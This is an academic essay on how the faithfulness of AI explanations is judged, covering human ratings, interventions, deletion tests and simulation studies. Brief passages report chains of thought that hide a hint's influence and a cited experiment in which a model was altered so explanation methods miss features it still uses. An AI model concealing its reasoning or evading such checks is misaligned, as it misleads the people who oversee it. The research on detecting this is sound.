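*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of the model's features suggested that it reached "Austin" through a feature for Texas. The experimenters suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". A person who knows nothing else about the model can see that this result supports the explanation.

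But the person checking 83 × 97 can multiply, whereas annotators in a rating study can't change a concept and see what happens to the output. Šekrst and Geld stress that a check has to be independent of the explanation it tests, and these annotators have little besides the explanation to judge by. The objection therefore shows that people can sometimes judge faithfulness, but not that the surveys measure it.

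The argument also depends on the assumption that the person who judges an explanation is the one who needs it. In the imaginary network with two numbers, an engineer who has read the weights knows that the zebra score is three times the grass activation. The engineer doesn't need an explanation but can tell someone who does that "zebra, because of stripes" is wrong. Nobody understands a large network that completely, but a researcher may well know how it responds to one concept.

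### Where correct answers can come from

The claim about labels is right if the labels must come from people looking at inputs and outputs. But an experimenter who built the situation or measured the model can get labels from that design or those measurements.

Psychologists have used this advantage with human subjects. Šekrst and Geld recall an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials the researchers secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Many did not notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and ordinary ones. The researchers could tell the explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choice.

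Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, did something comparable with chains of thought, the reasoning steps a language model writes before its answer. They took mathematics problems that a model had got wrong and asked again with a hint naming the right answer. They kept the chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, 185 from one model and 70 from another. In their printed example, the model derives the hinted answer so neatly that a reader could not tell it from genuine reasoning. The experimenters know about the hint because they added it, but their labels are still imperfect. The models solved 59% of these problems when asked again without the hint, so some of the switches might have happened anyway.

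Medical data can also supply labels. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied a model that predicts whether patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. He hid some test results from the complete records of 307 patients, and language models then wrote explanations of the predictions. Some explanations included claims about whether a missing test would change the assessment. Restoring the result showed whether the claim was true of the model, regardless of how sensible it sounded to a doctor. The human annotators' only role was to validate the program that extracted these claims from the text.

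Jacovi and Goldberg could accept all of this, because the labels come from interventions and not from anyone's opinion of an explanation. But then their claim that no labels are obtainable is too strong. Researchers can also use the labels to mark people's judgements right or wrong, and so test whether those judgements track faithfulness.

### Judging part of an explanation

Many of the explanations Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind highlight words in a text, and a highlighted word needs no name. A concept-based explanation claims both that a pattern in the network affects the output and that a name such as "stripes" is right for that pattern. An experimenter can test the first claim by intervening on the model. Testing the second involves people, because whether the name is right depends partly on whether they see a common property in the examples that activate the pattern.

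Suppose an intervention has shown that a direction drives the zebra score, and an analyst has labelled the direction "stripes". If people look at its examples and find grass in all of them but stripes in only a few, the label is wrong and so is the explanation. These people have helped test whether the explanation is faithful, although none of them was judging that. This seems to me the strongest objection to the argument as applied to concepts, but it requires well-chosen examples, since ordinary zebra photographs show both grass and stripes.

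The final step, from "people cannot tell" to "their judgement measures plausibility", is also incomplete, because ratings of plausibility would be useful indirect evidence if plausible explanations were usually faithful. *ICE* (2026) tested for this connection in a task where models judge whether one sentence follows from another. It measured the overlap between each explanation's highest-ranked words and the words human annotators had marked as reasons, then correlated that overlap with a faithfulness score based on interventions. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 examples per model, the test had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14.

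That is good evidence against using resemblance to human reasons as a stand-in for faithfulness. It is weaker evidence about ratings, because the annotators marked reasons for the correct answer rather than rating explanations. The faithfulness score was also unstable. For one model, it fell from 86.4% to 42.6% when the experimenters replaced words with other text instead of deleting them.

### When explanations help users

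Researchers who distrust ratings sometimes measure whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this isn't evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights could help people decide when to trust the model, but they don't show how it reached its output.

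Suppose the model sorts 100 film reviews into positive and negative and gets 80 right. A user who always accepts its answer also gets 80 right. A user who also sees the explainer's output notices that the model is wrong whenever commas are highlighted, reverses those 20 answers and gets all 100 right. Any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right, even an imperfect one, can help users in this way.

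The example shows that better decisions don't establish faithfulness. But Jacovi and Goldberg also call user performance "unrelated to faithfulness", which doesn't follow. Faithful explanations may also help users, for instance by revealing that a model relied on the background of a photograph. A better experiment would give a second group of users a light instead of the explanation, green for "probably right" and red for "probably wrong", with the same information about the model's reliability. If the explanation helped no more than the light, its content would have added nothing. If it helped more, it might still have done so by pointing out useful evidence that the model had ignored.

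The punctuation explainer would also score well on forward simulation if people saw its highlights while predicting. A reader who thinks a review is positive, but sees highlighted commas, would correctly predict that the model had called it negative. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) guard against such leaks by showing concept-based explanations only while the simulator is learning about the model, not during the test. Their simulators are language models, which can bypass the explanations, according to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

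### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They reason that there are more possible computations than short explanations, so some different computations must share an explanation, which will misdescribe at least one of them in some respect. A determined critic can therefore find a counterexample to almost any method. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and consider a long series of such refutations unproductive.

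They ask instead for criteria that allow researchers to call a method "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". One possibility is to measure faithfulness separately for each model and task, because a method might work for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but fail for question answering. Another is to measure it for particular inputs or groups of similar inputs, so that a user could trust explanations for those inputs even if the method fails on others. They leave the measures for others to develop.

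*Walk the Talk?* (2025) supplies such a measure for concepts in the questions put to a language model. It estimates two numbers for each concept:

- the causal effect, which is how much the model's answer changes when the concept's value changes;
- the explanation-implied effect, which depends on how likely the model's explanations are to say that the concept influenced the answer.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the effects that a model's explanations imply for each concept match the concepts' actual effects on its answers. Suppose changing a patient's age alters a model's medical advice considerably, while changing the patient's job has no effect. Explanations that usually mention the job and rarely the age would score badly. Explanations that usually mention the age but exaggerate the effect of a third concept would score better, though not perfectly.

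If faithfulness is a matter of degree, people have a role again, because somebody has to decide how much is enough. A doctor checking a diagnosis may need more faithfulness than a programmer looking for bugs. Choosing a measure can raise similar questions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that justifying this choice draws partly on institutional and normative considerations.

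Jacovi and Goldberg, who made the original argument, soon gave human readers a larger part. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They proposed "aligned faithfulness", which requires the causal story to be true of the model and to match what people take the explanation to mean. An accurate TCAV score would fail this test if readers took it for the share of the output due to the concept, and researchers have to ask readers to find out how they understand it.

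### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness has become standard. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) already assumed that participants' ratings capture how persuasive an explanation is, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) organises the evaluation of explanations around the same two properties. Researchers have been less consistent in repeating the argument for excluding human judgement. Kamalov cites Jacovi and Goldberg as saying that only faithfulness "can be evaluated without human judgement", but they said that faithfulness should be evaluated without it.

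Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, use this argument to explain why they ran no user study. They reason that language models have billions of parameters and nobody can yet trace how these produce an answer. This version is easier to defend than the original because it depends on what researchers currently know, which better tools could change.

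In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless had two experts label the faithfulness of more than 1,000 chains of thought. The experts marked over 300 as unfaithful, relying on visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided justifications. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable, but say that unfaithfulness often leaves observable traces. They cite Jacovi and Goldberg's original paper for this, although it makes no such claim.

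The experts' final agreement was high, with kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, but by then they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. This agreement shows that two people can learn to apply the same signs consistently, but it does not establish that the signs indicate unfaithfulness. If the text skips a step, for example, the model may have skipped it too.

Angdembay and colleagues found that 233 of the 340 "unfaithful" labels, or 69%, were on chains with wrong answers. The experts had marked 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. Shen and colleagues' own paper reports counts for a smaller set of chains, in which only 52% of the "unfaithful" labels were on chains with wrong answers. Whether the answer was wrong predicted the experts' labels at least as well as any of the purpose-built metrics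 that Angdembay and colleagues tried, though a language model acting as judge did better.

This is roughly what we would expect if the experts had judged plausibility, and Angdembay and colleagues think the experts could probably see whether each answer was correct. Models may also be less faithful when they are wrong, and the labels alone cannot separate the two explanations. But one result suggests the experts noticed something real. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on chains they had labelled by planting hints rather than using annotators, then tested the probes on the experts' labels for wrong answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.616 on average across layers, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained only on the questions did no better than chance, so the difficulty of the problems probably doesn't explain this score. The same test found nothing in Qwen-2.5-7B.

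*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) also relies on human labels, for models that control robots. Four annotators labelled 100 reasoning traces, and their majority vote was the standard for an automatic judge of faithfulness. The study split the question into five smaller ones, which probably made it easier to answer, but the average kappa between pairs of annotators was still only about 0.5 on two of the five.

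Other researchers accept the distinction but use plausibility to judge the model. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) has a language model classify each concept in an explanation as relevant or irrelevant to the task. As in *Salient ImageNet*, a spurious concept counts against the model, not the explanation. This works only if the explanation is faithful. One network had the least plausible explanations, and the paper acknowledges that its method of reading concepts from that network may be the cause.

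Researchers can accept the argument and still run user studies, as Sun (2026) does in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Sun, who was also joint first author of the paper that deliberately omitted a user study, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate properties. Sun tests faithfulness by changing inputs and models, and asks people whether explanations are clear, repetitive or helpful. In a study of fact-checking, participants generally considered the underlying evidence more reliable than the model's explanations. Sun also compared chains of thought before and after training meant to make them more faithful. Gains on some metrics came with a visibly better match between the reasoning and the answer, but gains on others barely changed the text, so readers would have been unlikely to notice them.

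## The view that interventions should settle the causal question

Even if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot judge faithfulness, someone still has to identify the concepts in an explanation. Many researchers therefore ask people to look at examples of a concept, name it and judge whether the examples belong together. They then intervene on the model or its input to test whether the concept affects the output.

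This arrangement is attractive because it gives each question to whoever has the evidence to answer it. An experimenter can also repeat an intervention for thousands of concepts, most of which no annotator will see.

People's expectations can even lead them to prefer the wrong explanation. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) compares three factorisation methods on a classifier that recognises grey hair. The top concept was hair under CRAFT, the forehead under ICE, and facial features under the paper's own method, which penalises concepts that fail to preserve the model's predictions. If the classifier does use facial features, raters who prefer the hair explanation are choosing the wrong one.

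### Removing concepts and putting them back

In a deletion test, the experimenter removes concepts one at a time, starting with the one that an explanation ranks highest, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the score falls steeply at first. An insertion test starts from a blank representation and adds the concepts in the same order, so a good ranking restores the score quickly.

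Suppose a classifier gives a zebra photograph 10 points, of which 6 are for grass, 3 for a mane and 1 for stripes. One explanation ranks the concepts in that order, and another ranks them in reverse.

| Score after | 0 concepts | 1 concept | 2 concepts | 3 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, grass first | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Deletion, stripes first | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Insertion, grass first | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
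| Insertion, stripes first | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Both tests favour the explanation that puts grass first.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same idea to a single set of concepts. Comprehensiveness is the full score minus the score without the set, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the full score minus the score with only the set, so lower is better, despite the name. An explanation that names only grass has a comprehensiveness of 10 − 4 = 6 and a sufficiency of 10 − 6 = 4. One that names only stripes has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 9.

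Bhusal and colleagues summarise each test as an area between 0 and 1, using the model's accuracy instead of a score. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their method got 0.89 for deletion, compared with 0.75 for CRAFT and 0.48 for ICE. For insertion, all three got above 0.9. On the dataset with the grey hair, their method averaged 0.635 for deletion over four classes, compared with 0.604 for CRAFT, so the claim about facial features rests on a small difference. People are supposed to judge what the image patches show, but Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation, so nobody independent confirmed that the patches show facial features.

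The usual control is to remove the same number of random concepts, much like the random directions in amnesic probing. If removing a random concept lowered the zebra photograph's score by 5 points on average, the 6-point drop from removing grass would be weak evidence that the model relies on grass in particular.

Random concepts can also expose a misleading result in concept bottleneck models. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe earlier findings that such a model can remain accurate when its concept layer is random. The class scores are

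y = W_F W_C φ(x)

where φ(x) stands for the activations, W_C turns them into concept scores and W_F turns concept scores into class scores. With enough concepts, training can find a W_F that undoes the random mixing in W_C, leaving almost the original classifier. A score with the label "yellow beak" would then affect the output, and deleting it would change the output, even though it had nothing to do with beaks. An intervention on the score can't detect this. A person who looks at the pictures with the highest "yellow beak" scores can.

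### Scoring readability and faithfulness separately

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether coherent concepts in Pythia-70M, a small language model, are usually also the important ones. If so, researchers could measure one property instead of both. The team scored 100 concepts from single neurons and 100 from a sparse autoencoder for readability and faithfulness.

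Their readability scores measure how similar in meaning a concept's words are, using either the words that activate it most or the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Three people also rated the concepts from 1 to 5, and the best automatic scores ranked them similarly, with rank correlations of 0.56 for input words and 0.67 for output words.

For faithfulness, Li and colleagues changed the activations h and measured the change in the output. One of their interventions adds a tiny amount of the concept's direction v. The other is an ablation that makes the smallest change needed to bring the concept's activation to zero:

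h̃ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

The correlations between readability and faithfulness ranged from 0.00 to 0.30, so how easy a concept is to understand is a poor guide to whether it drives the model's outputs. This supports scoring the two separately, though the correlations use the automatic readability scores, not the ratings.

The faithfulness measures correlated with one another at only about 0.5 on average. The effect of ablation on the model's error correlated at 0.13 with the effect of the tiny addition on the predicted word, which is lower than some of the correlations with readability. Random noise probably doesn't explain this, because each of these measures gave consistent results across batches of text. "Faithfulness" may cover several different quantities.

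Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, went further and designed an image classifier around the division of labour. They placed a sparse autoencoder inside the network, so the later layers receive only what its features reconstruct. For any particular picture, those layers act as a fixed set of weights. The score for a class is therefore exactly a sum of contributions, one per concept:

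score = contribution₁ + contribution₂ + …

For one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score.

Concept contributions that add up exactly to the score still don't measure the effect of removing a concept. The weights depend on the picture's activations, so removing a concept can change them, and removing one that contributed 2 points may lower the score by more or less than 2. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore ran deletion tests on 400 images. Deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the score and the accuracy faster than deleting them in the order given by two standard importance measures.

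In an early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The cause was a handful of features that were active in every picture and probably represent the average activation. Removing them ruins accuracy whatever the picture shows, so the collapse reveals little about individual pictures. When the experimenters protected those features, the collapse disappeared, but the contributions still gave the best ranking.

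The 38 volunteers who completed the survey saw the ten images that most activated a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent it was. The survey covered 200 concepts from the model and 60 ordinary channels from a similar network without the autoencoder. The volunteers rated the model's concepts clearly higher. They did not judge whether a concept influenced a prediction, so their ratings are not evidence for or against such influence.

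Each of the 200 concepts appeared in two versions, one with the relevant parts of the images highlighted and one without, and no volunteer saw both. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. A concept for upward-facing curves gained 2.5 points, presumably because ten photographs that each contain a curve somewhere don't seem to have anything in common without highlighting. However, the plotted comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and each version had only about four raters. Some of those low scores were probably due to chance, so the ratings would have risen somewhat if the concepts had been rated again without highlighting.

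### Explanations that do not add up to the output

Deletion tests tell us whether a concept matters, but an explanation usually also says how much. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that a reader should be able to work out the model's output from the concepts and their importance scores. Their measure, SURF, does this in the simplest way possible. It predicts the score for class i by multiplying the amount of each concept k in the picture, c_k, by its importance for the class, α_ik, and adding up the results:

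ŷ_i = Σ α_ik c_k

They compare these predictions with the model's real scores for all classes. They also convert both into probabilities and take half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives an error between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap). If the model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two classes and the explanation implies 0.5 for each, the error is 0.3.

Before applying SURF to existing methods, Kumar and Ahuja checked that it could detect a bad explanation. They started with a perfect one, made from the weights of the model's last layer, then randomised its importance scores, and then its concepts as well. SURF's error rose from 0 to 0.86 and then 0.88. An older measure still gave a perfect result with random importance scores, because it never uses them. Another measure inserts a small trained network between the concepts and the output. It recovered the model's top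 class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 98% with the random one, presumably because the trained network could compensate for the random concepts.

They then tested seven ways of discovering concepts on a classifier for 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class. The last column shows how well the explanation reproduces the order of all the classes.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
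|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Random explanation | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP have about the same probability error as the random explanation. Five of the methods usually recover the top class, but this is a weak test, because the model's own concepts with random importance scores also recovered it 97.5% of the time. On a second task, estimating people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder had an average error of 3.7 years and CDISCO had one of 32.6 years.

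How damaging this is depends on what the explanations are for. Most of these methods find a class's concepts using only pictures of that class, but SURF then applies the concepts for "zebra" to pictures of chairs and counts the errors. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one reason for the poor results. Someone who only wants to know why a zebra picture got a high zebra score may not care what the zebra concepts imply about chairs. But anyone who wants to know why the model chose "zebra" over "horse" needs both scores to be right.

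SURF covers only a network's last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum. It also doesn't change any concept, so strictly speaking it tests prediction rather than causation.

### Testing a person's judgement with an intervention

Human judgment and interventions can be combined. A person can decide which concepts a model should ignore, and an experimenter can then remove those concepts and see whether the model improves.

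Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced such a procedure, called SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Gender therefore predicted the label as well as profession did. They split the model's activations into sparse-autoencoder features and estimated each feature's effect on the classifier's output. A person marked which of the most influential features seemed irrelevant to profession, and the team ablated them. On new biographies with men and women in both professions, accuracy rose from about 62% to about 88%. Ablating random features made almost no difference.

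As in *Salient ImageNet*, the person only had to judge what each feature meant and whether it should matter. Here, accuracy on new data also tested that judgement. If the person had mistaken a feature about hospitals for one about women, removing it would probably have lowered accuracy. The improvement is therefore evidence that the person read the features correctly and that the classifier had relied on them. A failure would have been harder to interpret, since a wrong label and a poorly done ablation can produce the same result.

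User pruning works similarly. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models add a concept layer to an already trained network, which makes it easy to switch off individual concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, review an experiment in which participants looked at inputs and predictions, then chose which concepts to remove. The data had changed since training, so concepts that used to occur together no longer did. The participants' choices worked better than random pruning and, by Furby and colleagues' account, only slightly worse than fine-tuning or a greedy algorithm. The comparison with random pruning shows that the benefit came from which concepts the participants chose, not just from having fewer concepts.

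In their own experiments, Furby and colleagues instead asked people to correct a model's concepts for a single case. Earlier work had shown that bottleneck models become more accurate when a program replaces wrong concept scores with the true values, and they wanted to know whether this also works when people make the corrections. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a model that used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". In a second study, 104 mostly non-expert participants played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total of the player's hand. Many participants could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's prediction update.

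People's changes generally kept the concepts as accurate or made them more accurate in the skin study and with the less accurate of two blackjack models. The final predictions mostly didn't improve, except with that blackjack model. Only 14 of 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis in the skin study, and 29 of 243 altered its prediction in the blackjack study. The participants' own decisions weren't significantly more accurate when they used the sliders.

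Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weighted the concepts differently from the participants. Moving a slider is an intervention, so it provides evidence about the model that no rating could. A dermatologist might correctly judge that a lesion has scale and that scale matters to the diagnosis, yet find that correcting the model's score for scale leaves its answer unchanged.

The weak effect may have other causes, though. About half of the changes in the skin study were exploratory rather than clear corrections, and people typically changed two or three concepts per image, whereas a program can correct all of them. A score of exactly 1 may also be unlike the scores that the final layers usually receive from the model's concept predictor.

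The same study suggests that sliders help people avoid trusting a model too much. When participants used the sliders on a skin image, their diagnosis matched the model's original one 66% of the time, close to the model's accuracy of 70%. When they did not, it matched 82% of the time. But participants chose when to use the sliders, and someone who already doubts a diagnosis has more reason to use them.

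### Edited reviews

People can also intervene themselves, by changing the input. CEBaB, a benchmark that Eldar Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, consists of restaurant reviews and edited versions of them. Crowd workers rewrote each review to change what it said about one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) while trying to leave everything else alone. Other workers then labelled the edited reviews to check whether the edits had worked.

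Suppose that one review praises the lobster and complains about the waiter, and an edited version complains about both. If a model predicts 3.8 stars for the first and 2.1 for the second, the effect of changing the opinion of the food is −1.7 stars. An explanation method that estimates the effect at −0.2 stars is off by 1.5. People are good at writing a believable review with a different view of the food, and they don't have to judge the model or the explanation.

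Human edits can change more than the intended concept. A writer who changes delicious lobster to rubbery lobster may also make the whole review angrier, and the model may react to the anger. *LIBERTy*, a 2026 benchmark, treats human edits as an imperfect stand-in for true counterfactuals. It defines in advance how the concepts in a text depend on one another, and a language model writes the texts from that plan. When an experimenter changes one concept, the concepts that depend on it change too. The measured effect includes these further changes, so it differs slightly from the effect in CEBaB, which holds the other concepts fixed.

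### Where interventions mislead

Kumar and Ahuja think deletion tests are too unreliable to use, partly because it is unclear how to delete a concept. Researchers have painted image regions grey, filled them in with plausible background, and set concept activations or some of the model's weights to zero. None of these methods is guaranteed to remove the whole concept and nothing else. Averaging over realistic replacement values would be better, but it takes a lot of computation.

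They also object that deletion can push a model into states that never occur on real data, where its behaviour may be meaningless. They cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately exploited this by altering a model's behaviour on artificial inputs, so that explanation methods would miss the undesirable features it still used on real inputs. The features in *FaCT* that were active in every picture show that the problem can also arise by accident.

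These are good reasons to distrust a single deletion curve, but giving up interventions can leave a wrong explanation undetected. For example, the network whose zebra score is three times the amount of grass might be tested only on pictures with equal amounts of grass and stripes. The formula "three times the stripes" would then reproduce every score perfectly, so SURF would detect no error in an explanation based on stripes. To show that stripes have no effect, an experimenter has to make a picture with different amounts of the two, which means showing the network something unusual. Edited reviews and retouched photographs are probably the best compromise, because they can separate concepts while still looking like ordinary inputs.

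Correlated concepts are also a problem for interventions inside the model. Even an ablation that makes the smallest possible change, like Li and colleagues', removes some information about grass if the concept's direction overlaps with the direction for grass, as it did in the network with two numbers. Random directions are a poor control for this error, as they were for LACOAT's ablation. A better control is to ablate a concept that is just as strongly correlated with grass but that the model is known to ignore.

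The tests can also contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose the classifier from the earlier example instead gives 6 points if the picture has grass or a mane, with nothing extra for both, and 4 points for stripes. A picture with all three still scores 10.

| Explanation | Score without the concept | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only the concept | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
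|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Stripes | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Stripes rank above grass on comprehensiveness because the mane makes up for missing grass, but grass ranks above stripes on sufficiency because grass alone produces a higher score than stripes alone. Both calculations are correct, and more data would not make them agree.

Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to ambiguity in the explanations. "Because of grass" could mean that the score depends on grass or that grass is enough to produce a high score. They analyse explanations that highlight input features, not concepts, but the ambiguity is the same. In their framework, every test requires choosing which comparisons to make, what counts as a good result and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing tests in these terms.

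Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that groups related features into factors, such as credit history, so it resembles a concept-based explanation. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, divides the difference in score among the factors and reports the largest. With a different reference profile, it could report different reasons for the same refusal. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their chances, but the factor with the largest share of the difference may be one the applicant cannot change. Intervening on the model cannot determine which comparison the notice should make.

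## The view that people should be tested and not asked

Interventions can measure how a concept affects a model's output, but not whether people learn anything true from reading an explanation of the model. Researchers can check this by testing the readers. If an explanation conveys what drives a model, people who have seen it should predict the model's outputs better than people who have not.

Testing whether people can predict a model's outputs from an explanation has an advantage over asking them to rate it. A convincing but false explanation may get good ratings, but people who believe it should predict the wrong outputs. Researchers can check the predictions by running the model, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation is faithful.

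Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tests of this kind in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, people also receive the output and work out what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered both tests as simpler substitutes for testing explanations in real use, for example with doctors making diagnoses. Later researchers adapted both designs.

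### How a forward simulation study works

A careful study has three stages.

1. In the training phase, participants see a series of inputs with the model's outputs. One group also sees explanations, and a control group does not.
2. In the test phase, everyone sees new inputs without the outputs and predicts what the model did. In the stricter designs, nobody sees explanations at this stage.
3. The researchers count a prediction as right if it matches the model's output, even if the model was wrong. The result is the accuracy of the explanation group minus the accuracy of the control group.

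The control group is necessary because people can learn a lot about a model from examples alone. The knowledge they bring to the task also causes a less obvious problem when the model is usually right.

Suppose a model sorts pictures into zebras and horses and answers "zebra" whenever there is grass. Most of the zebras in the test pictures stand on grass and most of the horses stand in stables, so the model gets 90 of 100 pictures right. The table shows how many of the model's outputs three participants would predict correctly, on these pictures and on a second set where the model is right only half the time.

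| What the participant does | Model right on 90 of 100 | Model right on 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the animal and ignores the model | 90 | 50 |
| Looks for stripes, after a false explanation | 90 | 50 |
| Looks for grass, after a true explanation | 100 | 100 |

On the first set, the participant with the false explanation scores 90%, but this isn't good evidence that the explanation works, because the participant who ignored the model scores the same. The true explanation adds only 10 points, because it makes a difference on only 10 pictures. On the balanced set, naming the animal scores 50%, the same as guessing at random, and the true explanation adds 50 points.

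Correct and wrong outputs also need to be balanced within each class. If the 50 correct outputs were all for zebras and the 50 wrong ones all for horses, the model would have labelled every picture "zebra". A participant who noticed this could score 100% without knowing anything about grass. Using 25 pictures of each kind avoids this: zebras labelled as zebras, zebras labelled as horses, horses labelled as horses, and horses labelled as zebras.

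### Predicting what happens after a change

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, balanced their test items in this way and also changed the counterfactual test. Their participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited input, and predicted the output for the edited input. This is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent the edits. *Rules or Weights?*, a 2026 study of how users understand explanations, uses a version closer to the original test, in which users change an attribute themselves to get a different output.

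In the zebra example, a participant might see a zebra on grass, learn that the model answered "zebra", and then see the same picture with sand in place of the grass. Someone who knows that the model relies on grass will predict "horse". Half of the edits should change the output and half should leave it unchanged, so that participants can't score well by always giving the same answer.

Of the tasks researchers give people, predicting the effect of a change comes closest to testing the claim that a concept drives the model's output.

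### The first controlled studies

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on two classifiers, one for film reviews and one that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were weighted words or attributes, rules, similar examples, edits that flip the output, and a combination of these. None of them used concepts found in a network's activations, but the study shaped later tests of explanations that do.

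The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. For the forward test, they studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs. The change in accuracy was the estimated effect of the explanations. The forward and counterfactual tests produced 2,166 predictions in total.

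Only two effects were clearly positive. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a weighted sum of a few features, improved accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). The method that showed similar examples improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). Hase and Bansal report 20 overlapping comparisons, and one in 20 would pass their significance test by chance. But the intervals are so wide that most of the other methods could also provide a 10-point benefit.

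The students also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system had reached its output. These ratings did not predict whether a student would answer the counterfactual item correctly. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but had no clear effect on accuracy. Hase and Bansal note that they have not shown there is no relationship. Still, this is direct evidence for testing people, because the same students rated the explanations and used them.

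One of their failures shows that an explanation can be true and still not help people predict a model's output. The model had rated a review as positive, and a rule-based explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The edited review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", along with some other changes. The rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the edited one. After seeing explanations of various kinds, the students got only 7 of 13 predictions right. As with the two readings of "because of grass", knowing that something is enough to produce an output doesn't tell people what happens without it.

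Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always saw the items first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. They used separate groups instead. They recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed results from about 720 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's outputs and then predicted the outputs for seven new pictures without seeing any explanations.

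Most groups saw attribution maps during training, which highlight the parts of a picture that a method considers important. One group saw no explanations. Another saw maps that had nothing to do with the model, in case any extra material made people pay more attention. There were three tasks:

- telling huskies from wolves, with a model that relied on the background, such as snow or grass
- telling apart the leaves of two plant families that people cannot distinguish by shape
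- telling kit foxes from red foxes, which the model often confused.

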